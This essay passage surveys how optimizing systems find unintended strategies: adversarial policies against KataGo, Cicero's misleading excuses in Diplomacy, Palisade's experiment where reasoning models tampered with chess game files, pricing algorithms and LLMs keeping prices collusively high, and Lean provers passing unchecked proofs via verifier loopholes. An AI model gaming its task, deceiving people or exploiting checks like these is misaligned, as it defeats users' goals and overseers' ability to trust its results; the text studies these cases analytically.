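Thompson's and Layzell's circuits could use the room around them because evolution tested them on real hardware. A program that learns the board game Go in software has no physical surroundings to use. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successor still found moves that experts had not foreseen, but all of these were moves on the board. A language model that plays chess by typing commands into a computer has a similar objective but a much larger action space. Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, gave several language models this task in early 2025, and some tampered with the game instead of just playing it.

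### Surprising moves that stayed on the board

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of it than the other. In the second game of its 2016 match against the leading professional Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played the "Move 37" mentioned earlier, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, DeepMind's David Silver recalled that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move also surprised DeepMind's staff in the London office, who spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo was planning. It helped AlphaGo win the game.

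AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. According to Silver, it rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study and play.

The objective in both cases was to win, and nothing in it discouraged strange strategies. Those strategies still consisted only of moves on the board, for three reasons.

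A Go program's output channel limits what it can do. On each turn, it can choose one of at most 361 points or pass, and the software running the game rejects anything else. The simulated world in which AlphaGo Zero trained also limited the strategies it could learn. Its opponent was a copy of itself, and a few lines of code decided who had won, so it could not win by bribing an opponent or misleading a judge. A strategy that affected anything outside the game could not have raised the score, so training would not have reinforced it. By contrast, Layzell's circuits gained points by using a signal from across the room.

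The remaining reason is that AlphaGo Zero had no information about anything except Go. Its input described stones on a grid. Drexler's point that a system's outputs won't contain information missing from its inputs applies almost perfectly here, because nobody could infer from the rules of Go that humans exist.

The program's output channel limits which solutions it can reach, and its training environment and lack of knowledge limit which ones it can find. Either limit alone would have ruled out most of the ways Yudkowsky lists to win a chess game in a real room. AlphaGo Zero would not have known how to write a threatening letter even if DeepMind had connected it to an email account. If a program knew a lot about people but could only place stones, the worst it could do would be to choose moves that a particular opponent was likely to misread.

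AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for Drexler's bounded services, since it shows that a system can be far better than any human at its task and unable to do anything else. However, its objective contributed little to this narrowness. The objective was bounded in that every game ends and a win counts only once, but Drexler's argument also relies on penalties for resource use and side effects, which the objective lacked. Few useful services could operate under all three of AlphaGo Zero's limits. A service that designs reactors, for example, has to know some physics and talk to its customers.

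The limits also depend on the software implementing the game correctly. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that were learning to fight in the video game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area where the researchers' program controlled them, because the game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. Their scores rose, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they watched the battles. Go's rules are short enough for programmers to check for such errors, but a commercial video game is much more complicated.

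### How a weak player beats KataGo

A program that is safely confined to a board can still have serious weaknesses in its play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for strategies that would defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacking program, the *adversary*, could only place stones or pass. Go programs normally train against copies of themselves, but the adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's response to any position but had no access to KataGo's parameters.

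The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead. It won by creating positions in which KataGo passed too early. When the adversary also passed, the game ended, and the computer scoring rules gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained the adversary's stones. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version.

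They repeated the training against the patched program and got a completely different strategy. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. That estimate often falls only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it.

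Letting KataGo examine more positions before each move only partly helps. With 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million, which would take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage.

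The rules, the available moves and the aim of winning had not changed since KataGo's release in 2019. Many enthusiasts and professionals used the program, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The winning strategies were always reachable, and the researchers found them by changing the opponent the search trained against. So a domain can be well characterized, in that we know nothing will happen outside the board, even if we don't know how the game will go.

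This matters for Drexler's design service, which relies on AI critics to screen proposals. A system that keeps adjusting its designs until a fixed critic approves them is in much the same position as the adversary, and it may find designs that fool the critic instead of good ones. Several critics would help if they had different weaknesses, but different Go programs share this one. The adversary trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used the method to beat several other programs.

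### Patching the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move using a slightly different version of the attack.

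Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how new attacks fared against each defence.

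| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attacks, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use some kind of ring. People see the variations as minor and find them about equally easy to defend against, but a defence that KataGo learned against one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack, without a ring, on the December 2023 version. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and then couldn't take a stone back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when it searched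 further.

The pattern resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, in which each patch leads to a similar plan that the patch doesn't block. Here the difficulty arises because the program misjudges some positions and an opponent searches for them. It does not come from a badly written score, since people can define the game's objective exactly.

The defences still meant that attacks took more computing power, and the 81% attack in the table won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Training against a known attack also took little computing power compared with finding a new one. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. They also suspect that a program gets too little variety from playing only against copies of itself. If so, the weakness comes partly from how Go programs train and may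 be less common in other systems.

### From moves to messages

In 2022, Meta AI built two systems for Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between European powers. Diplodocus played a version without conversation, and Cicero played the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Diplodocus found unusual strategies, such as abandoning its whole homeland and retaking it later, but it could influence people only through its moves. Cicero had a wider output channel because it could also send them messages.

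Cicero could also send messages. Its developers had designed it to keep them consistent with its plans, and a filter removed any that would hurt its position. When it was about to act against another player's wishes, it often sent nothing, then apologized on the next turn for not having seen the player's message in time. People often believed this. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that the excuse presumably came from the training data, where people often say such things after a silence.

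The added actions may not fully explain this, because Cicero also had to learn how people talk during the game. Developers rarely give a system a new kind of output without also giving it the knowledge to use it, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The same problem affects any comparison between Go programs and language models.

Language models bring broad knowledge to a board game even when they can only make legal moves. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models from early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play 40 chess games against each opponent. On each turn, a model received the position and the earlier moves as text and had to return one move. If the move was illegal, the model could try again, but after four failed attempts it lost the game. The models had no tools, so even one that could explain how to tamper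 with a chess program had no way to do it.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) allows a language model three actions: looking at the board, listing the legal moves and making a move. It first tests models against an opponent that moves at random, then has the better ones play a chess engine with adjustable strength. In both set-ups, the software enforces the rules, and a losing model can only keep playing or forfeit.

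### Palisade's chess experiment

Palisade removed this restriction. Fortune (2025) reported that the models played Black against Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess engines, and entered their moves through a *shell*, a program for typing commands to a computer. The shell also let them view and change the files that ran the game. Palisade told the models to win against a powerful chess engine, explained how to submit moves and invited them to look around first.

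López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that Palisade ran hundreds of tests between 10 January and 13 February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to bypass the game in 37% of its tests and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Both are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they act. Only o1-preview won this way, in 6% of its games, so roughly one in six of its attempts succeeded. None of the other models tested, which included o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview, tried this without further prompting. In a later summary of the study, Palisade adds that OpenAI's newer o3 often did so by default.

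Klein's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* describes models that ran a second copy of Stockfish to get advice, replaced the opposing engine, or changed the stored position to one that favoured them. *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025), on the blog Schneier on Security, reports that o1-preview, while losing a game, wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". Such notes are useful evidence of how a model reached an action, but they may not fully explain what caused it.

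Palisade also tried a prompt that described Stockfish as exceptionally strong and "immune to confusion". With this prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o went from almost never tampering with the game to doing so more than two-thirds of the time. The models had the same shell and the same goal of winning, but more reason to think that ordinary play would fail.

This fits the earlier argument that harmful strategies become more attractive as a task becomes harder to do by ordinary means. A model playing Stockfish has almost no chance of winning normally, so even a method that works one time in six is a large improvement. In Drexler's terms, the strange plan offered a large gain and had almost no downside. The prompt described no penalty for being caught, so the experiment does not test whether penalties would have discouraged the plan.

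The models all had access to the shell, but their tampering rates under the standard prompt ranged from almost zero to 37%. Klein reports that o1, the release version of o1-preview, did not tamper with the game. The action space made tampering possible, and the models' training strongly affected whether they did it.

### Whether the models cheated

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to calling this cheating. López quotes him as saying that the models solved the task with the moves available to them, and that rewriting the position was one of those moves. López adds that if the researchers had told the models to follow the rules and the models had still broken them, that would be an alignment problem.

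Other critics pointed out that the prompt told the models to "win" rather than to "play". A programmer testing a chess engine might edit a game file for good reasons, and the models did not break through any security to reach the files. Defenders of the study replied that specification gaming is what happens when an instruction leaves room for an unwanted solution, and that people often give AI systems instructions this loose. According to Klein, Palisade answered that we want AI systems to be trustworthy and to help people instead of cheating them.

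The critics are right that the experiment does not show a model defying its instructions. But we can still learn about narrow objectives from it without deciding whether the models cheated. "Win this game" is a small task with a clear end, and it didn't rule out winning by replacing the opponent.

David Joerg of Chess.com concluded from this that if we want an AI system to follow our rules, we have to state exactly what they are. This is easier in chess than in most settings, because people have already written down which moves are legal. Palisade could have told the models to win using only legal moves, which would be a list of what is permitted, like the approved roads in the delivery example. But this instruction would still allow one of the methods, taking advice from a second copy of Stockfish, because a model that does so plays only legal moves. The tests that allow no tools rule out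 this method without having to mention it.

Palisade chose an opponent that the models could not beat and gave them an easy way around it, so 37% is not an estimate of how often models do this in ordinary work. Records of coding agents, which also use a shell, are better evidence of that.

### Separating access from knowledge

AlphaGo and o1-preview differ in what they know and how they were trained, as well as in access to a shell, so the shell alone may not explain why they behave differently. AlphaGo Zero had no exposure to computer files, whereas language models learn from a great deal of text about programming, chess engines and cheating. When Palisade asked language models how they would win against a chess engine, without giving them the means to act on their answers, some suggested using another engine or altering the game.

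Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI researchers varied agents' prior training but kept the available actions the same. The researchers trained the agents to play the video game Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse, rewarding them for obtaining certain items. A glitch in the game made an item appear in the inventory although the player had not made it and could not use it, and the reward still counted it. An agent first trained on a broad collection of human play exploited the glitch, but one first trained only on the opening minutes of human games did not. The researchers think the second agent was already good enough at making the items properly.

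In another case, prior knowledge seems to have helped a system find an exploit. Researchers trained an agent on the dungeon game NetHack with additional rewards based on a language model's judgments of progress. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and it was scored as succeeding 40% of the time even though it stayed on the first level. It ate a mold that caused hallucinations, which made monsters change their appearance at random, and the program counted a success when a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this strategy. The extra rewards changed the objective as well as the agent's knowledge, so this comparison isolates the effect of knowledge less well than the one in Minecraft.

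A better chess experiment would vary access and knowledge separately. Existing work covers three of the four combinations.

| Player | Legal moves only | Legal moves and a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Program that knows only chess | Ordinary chess engines | Not covered by these studies |
| General language model | *Game Arena*, *LLM CHESS* | Palisade's experiment |

The three sets of results also come from different opponents and instructions, so the experiment would have to keep these the same. To fill the empty cell, researchers could train a chess program from scratch and let it type characters into a shell as well as make moves. It would probably never learn to tamper with the game. If the command it needs has 20 characters and each could be any of 50 symbols, there are about 10^34 possibilities, and almost none would do anything useful. The result might change if the researchers replaced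 typing with ten buttons, one of which reset the board to a winning position, because a program that knew only chess could then find the exploit by pressing buttons at random.

Researchers could give the same language model a shell in every game and vary whether it can change the game's files, whether the instructions forbid outside help and tampering, and whether it has a realistic chance of winning normally. Comparing games with and without a shell would not be enough, because a model without one cannot tamper with the files. The three variables give eight combinations. Even with 100 games per combination, finding no tampering in one would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

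If clear instructions stopped the tampering even though the model could still change the files, that would support Drexler's view that a better-specified task can be enough. If the model kept trying to get around the instructions and only locked files stopped it, that would support Yudkowsky's emphasis on restricting the options. Repeating the games with models that shared their initial training but differed in later training would show how much of the behaviour comes from knowledge gained in initial training and how much from what developers later rewarded.

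## Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

Palisade's language models could take an enormous range of actions through a shell, but a shop's pricing program needs far fewer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated programs that each had the objective of maximizing one firm's profit and could only choose among 15 prices. The programs learned to keep prices well above the competitive level, although nobody told them to and they could not communicate.

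### Two firms and fifteen prices

In the main experiment, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. They set their prices at the same time in every round, and each customer then buys from one firm or from neither. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from the first firm is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

If each firm chose its best price for a single round, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. This is the competitive price. If one owner controlled both firms, the most profitable price would be about 1.92, the monopoly price. The formula gives these profits for a market of 100 potential customers:

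| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.65 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

Both firms earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, but each can earn even more for one round by undercutting the other. High prices are therefore hard to sustain unless undercutting leads to losses later.

The programs use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run value of charging price *a* in situation *s*, where *s* is the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round, it updates one entry:

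new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest value in the table for that situation. The learning rate α is 0.15, and δ, the weight on the future, is 0.95. For example, if the old value is 600, the profit is 34 and the highest value for the new situation is 620, the updated value is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (34 + 589), or about 603.

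At first, the programs choose prices at random. The chance of a random choice falls to about 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. When a program doesn't choose at random, it chooses the price with the highest estimate. A session ends when both programs' preferred prices in every situation have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

### Counting the strategies

With 15 prices for each firm, the last round has 15 × 15 = 225 possible outcomes. A strategy specifies a price to set after each outcome, so each firm has 15^225, or about 4 × 10^264, possible strategies. Many would look the same in practice, because most outcomes never occur once prices settle, but there are still far too many to check one by one. A program with no memory would have only 15 strategies, one for each price.

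Repetition makes the number of possible strategies large, but if demand never changed, a firm with no competitors would gain nothing from the extra ones, because it could do no better than charge the same price every round. Strategies that respond to the last round become worthwhile because another program is also adapting.

The short list of prices limits the harm, because no program can charge more than the highest price on it, about 1.97. A list that stopped at 1.47 would rule out high prices. But whoever wrote it would have to know the competitive price, which is much harder to work out in a real market, where costs and demand change.

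When Calvano and colleagues allowed 100 prices instead of 15, each firm had 100^10,000 possible strategies, but the programs raised profits less. Good strategies were probably harder to find because the programs had far more table entries to learn and did no additional exploration.

### Forcing one program to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues measure success by the *profit gain*,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

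where π is now a firm's average profit once prices have settled, π_N is its profit at the competitive price and π_M is its profit at the monopoly price. The gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, which means a profit of about 32 per 100 potential customers instead of 22. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

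Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for firms that keep prices high by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts, so high prices alone do not prove it. To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program responded by lowering its own price, typically to about 1.54 in sessions that had settled at 1.78. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price first lost more from this response than it gained from the cut.

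Two further tests support this interpretation. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, made only modest gains. When δ was 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the gain dropped to 16%. Much of that remaining gain could be due to the price list not including the exact competitive price.

### Collusion or unfinished learning

Critics suspect that the programs keep prices high because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable. If so, better optimizers might bring prices down. But if punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, there is no reason to expect better optimizers to stop colluding.

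The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes raised an early version of this objection, according to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026). They studied programs that considered only immediate profit, and found that prices fell to the competitive level when the programs also learned what every other price would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those programs explored mechanically, whereas programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

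Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then tested the punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced cut. But in 960 of the pairs, when they forced one program to *raise* its price, its rival also responded with a cut. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from all 225 situations, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.

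They also calculated the most profitable strategy against each program's partner. A single price cut usually lost money, as in the original study, but the best strategy raised long-run profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try these more profitable strategies.

This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' report that, in about half of their main sessions, both programs were responding optimally to each other once prices had settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only one-step changes. Their training procedure also differed from the original. When they followed the original stopping rule more closely, the average improvement fell to 10.4%, though they trained only five pairs this way. Their results weaken the case that the programs punished each other effectively, but do not cast doubt on the high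 prices.

Both teams found that the behaviour depends on which programs are paired. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It rose again as the programs adapted, which took less than a tenth of the original learning time.

Studies of other learning methods have had mixed results. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn collusive strategies much faster, and that these strategies are best responses to each other, so failure to notice a profitable price cut cannot explain those cases. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes work in which enough random exploration prevented Q-learning programs from colluding.

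*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard learning methods in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairings ended near the competitive price, but two copies of one method kept prices close to the maximum. Pairs that could calculate what every price would have earned reached competitive prices fastest. The objective and the available prices were the same throughout, so the learning method strongly affected which strategy the programs selected.

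### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for similar effects at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may also differ in other ways, they used adoption across each company, which is less likely to reflect conditions at a single station.

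In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that adopting the software raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. In their 2020 working paper, margins in areas with two stations did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did.

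This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how the software chose prices. The stations' software probably didn't learn the way the simulated programs did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that petrol prices change about once an hour, and at that rate a million rounds would take 114 years. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but the 2025 survey finds little evidence that they use Q-learning.

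### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each copy received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and could write notes for its next turn. The researchers prompted each copy to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or punishment.

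Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts the researchers compared. One prompt repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The first led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to the monopoly level. A firm could easily choose the first wording without expecting it to affect competition.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written plans affected their prices. They returned to an earlier point in a session and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then raised its next price by about 5% of the gap between the monopoly price and the production cost. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. Worry about price wars therefore seems to be one cause of the high prices, though replacing the notes also removed other information.

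In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponded to a profit gain of about 43%. The newer model still kept prices high, but it captured less of the possible extra profit than the Q-learning programs did.

Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm sets up the same kind of model can matter as much as the prompt. Models that saw a full record of both firms' prices and chose a price every round could keep prices high. Models that saw only summaries of past results, and updated a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one difference.

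### The missing cost to customers

This service fits much of Drexler's description of a bounded task. The Q-learning programs produce only prices, use little computing power and have no information about the world beyond the previous round. Penalizing them for computation would not discourage collusion, because every strategy fits in a table of the same size.

However, the task has no end, and the programs give future profit a lot of weight. Reducing that weight removed most of the profit gain, which fits the MONA results on shorter horizons. The same change had less effect when given to a language model as an instruction. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685.

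The objective also doesn't penalize harm to customers. Under the demand formula, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the two firms' combined profit by about 23 per 100 potential customers and lowers the standard measure of consumer benefit by about 39. If each program's score subtracted half of that loss, the move would add about 11.5 points for the firm's share of the profit and take away about 19.5, so the monopoly price would score worse than the competitive one.

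*Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) proposes a penalty in the Q-learning rule that is large enough to eliminate collusion. The right size depends on the market, so whoever sets the penalty must know a good deal about demand and costs.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), simply telling language models to avoid collusion lowered prices to between 1.03 and 1.05, close to the cost of production. This supports Drexler's view that changing a system's objective can prevent a harmful strategy even when the system could still carry it out. But these prices were below the ordinary competitive level, so a firm using this instruction would give up profit.

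Firms have little reason to add such a cost voluntarily, because a pricing program that keeps prices high earns them the profit they asked for. In Palisade's chess experiment, by contrast, tampering defeated the apparent purpose of the task. Some firms may not realize that their program is keeping prices high. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

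Checking individual prices would not help much either, because a price of 1.78 looks ordinary unless the checker knows the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could obtain a firm's program and test it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with a human manager. Regulators would need to test it with the programs it competes against, since a trained program may stop keeping prices high when paired with a new competitor.

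## Proof search and program search against an automatic checker

A formal mathematical proof is much easier to judge than a price, because a program can check every step. Formal mathematics should therefore suit Drexler's view. AI systems now work in it on a large scale. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs written for Lean, an automatic checker.

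### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. The user writes a statement and then a series of *tactics*, commands such as "simplify" or "use induction". Lean runs the tactics to build a complete derivation, and a program called the *kernel* checks that the derivation proves the statement. A faulty tactic should do no harm, because the kernel will reject a faulty derivation, so nobody has to trust a language model that writes tactics.

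In Lean, a user can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`. Lean then gives a warning and treats the missing step as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks. Blue double ticks in the editor mean that the kernel has accepted a proof, but an earlier theorem it relies on may still have a gap. To find such gaps, the user can have Lean list every axiom behind the result and check that only three standard ones appear. The strictest check uses a tool called *comparator*. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the proof in a *sandbox*, which limits the code's access to the computer. Outside the sandbox, comparator runs the kernel again and checks that the proof matches the original statement.

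The guide classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code that tries to mislead the user. Even with comparator, people have to trust the kernel, the software around it and the formal statement. Researchers have documented failures in all three.

### A gap that Lean did not report

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) is a language model that learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. One problem it was given concerned an *n* × *n* grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are orthogonal, meaning the products of their matching entries add to zero. The model had to show that if *a* rows and *b* columns meet only in 1s, then *ab* is at most *n*.

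The smaller version of the model rewrote *ab* and *n* as cardinal numbers, which mathematicians use to compare the sizes of sets. It still had to show that the first was no larger than the second, which was the original problem. It then used `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for helpful theorems. People use it while working on a proof, and leaving it in the final version has the same effect as `sorry`.

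Lean should have given a warning, but in the version the model used, `apply?` left the gap without recording an error. The cardinal numbers then caused a separate error that stopped Lean before it sent the theorem to the kernel or gave the usual warning. Lean reported no problems, so the proof appeared to succeed even though the kernel never checked it.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) counts at least three such proofs among those DeepSeek claimed. *LeanTree* (2025) had already identified two of them as incorrect. *LeanTree* suggests that the smaller model may have learned to exploit `apply?`, which would help explain why it beat a much larger version on some problems involving cardinal numbers. This is plausible, because cardinal numbers were part of what hid the gap, but *LeanTree* does not test it.

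Lean's developers fixed the flaw in version 4.20.0. Before that, researchers could protect themselves by banning `apply?` or checking the axioms. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another proof by the smaller model that passed a scan for the word `sorry`, although its axiom list showed that it had a gap. The scan prohibits one word, so a different command with the same effect gets past it, as in Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy. The axiom check permits only three axioms, so it rejects a gap whichever command created it.

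Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". A few proofs from one model are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially if the larger version did not learn the same trick.

Errors in Lean's compiled code can also let invalid proofs pass. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits explains how it obtained blue ticks for a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The proof exploited a flaw in a function that extracts part of a string. The firm found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers then corrected a mismatch between the function's logical definition and what it did when it ran. Such mismatches matter because Lean lets some proofs rely on the results of compiled code, which the kernel does not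 check.

### False proofs that the kernel accepted

A flaw in the kernel is more serious because it can allow a proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. In Lean's logic, every other statement follows from "False".

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which is still unresolved, says that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, but it exploited the fact that Lean was missing checks on certain data types that are defined in terms of themselves. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour, according to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug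 #14576*.

Exploiting this flaw also worked against comparator, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have this flaw, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

People using AI found at least four other flaws between July and September. In the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one, and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported.

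| Flaw | Found by | Would another check have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in some definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, comparator |
| Missing checks on nested data types | Ramana Kumar | Yes, nanoda, unless the proof also exploited nanoda's own flaw |
| Stored comparisons that affected later answers | OpenAI's internal models | Yes, nanoda |
| Faulty test of whether something is a proposition | OpenAI's internal models | Not nanoda; probably another checker, lean4lean |
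| Memory error when a counter overflowed | OpenAI's internal models | Yes, a kernel that does not use Lean's runtime |

A second kernel helps most when errors occur by chance. If each of two kernels accepted one false proof in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But someone who knows a flaw in each kernel can write a proof that exploits both. Lean's developers plan to support more independent kernels, which would make such a proof harder to write.

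According to the release notes for version 4.34.0, all three of OpenAI's exploits needed deliberately constructed input. The people who found these flaws were mostly looking for them, so the cases do not show that a model asked for an ordinary proof would attack the kernel. But they show that AI makes such flaws easier to find, which helps both developers and anyone who wants to pass off a false proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that no certificate guarantees that the current kernel accepts only valid derivations. OpenAI built its October collection with a version of Lean released after these fixes.

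### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel could not check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerns an endless string of a's and b's that repeats every *N* letters, where *N* is the smallest number for which this is true. The formal version required that the string not repeat after any smaller number of letters. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting a string by 0 letters always leaves it unchanged. No string could meet the requirement, so a prover could assume the requirement and derive any conclusion in a few lines. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

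Other mistakes make a problem impossible. A second CombiBench problem is to prove that 997 points in a plane, joined in pairs, produce at least 1,991 different midpoints. The formal version did not require the points to be distinct, so all 997 could be in the same place, which would give only one midpoint.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. They found 398 faults that a program could confirm, more than half of them in a single benchmark. These counts don't give the true share of faulty problems, because the versions overlap and automatic checks miss many mistakes of meaning. They also corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on them. Neither had solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Misstated problems can therefore lower a prover's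 score as well as raise it.

The best-known case is problem 124 on a website of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle solved it in Lean without human help. In Nguyễn's online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked someone to confirm that the formal statement was correct before everyone got excited. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key condition. Without it, the answer follows from a known result.

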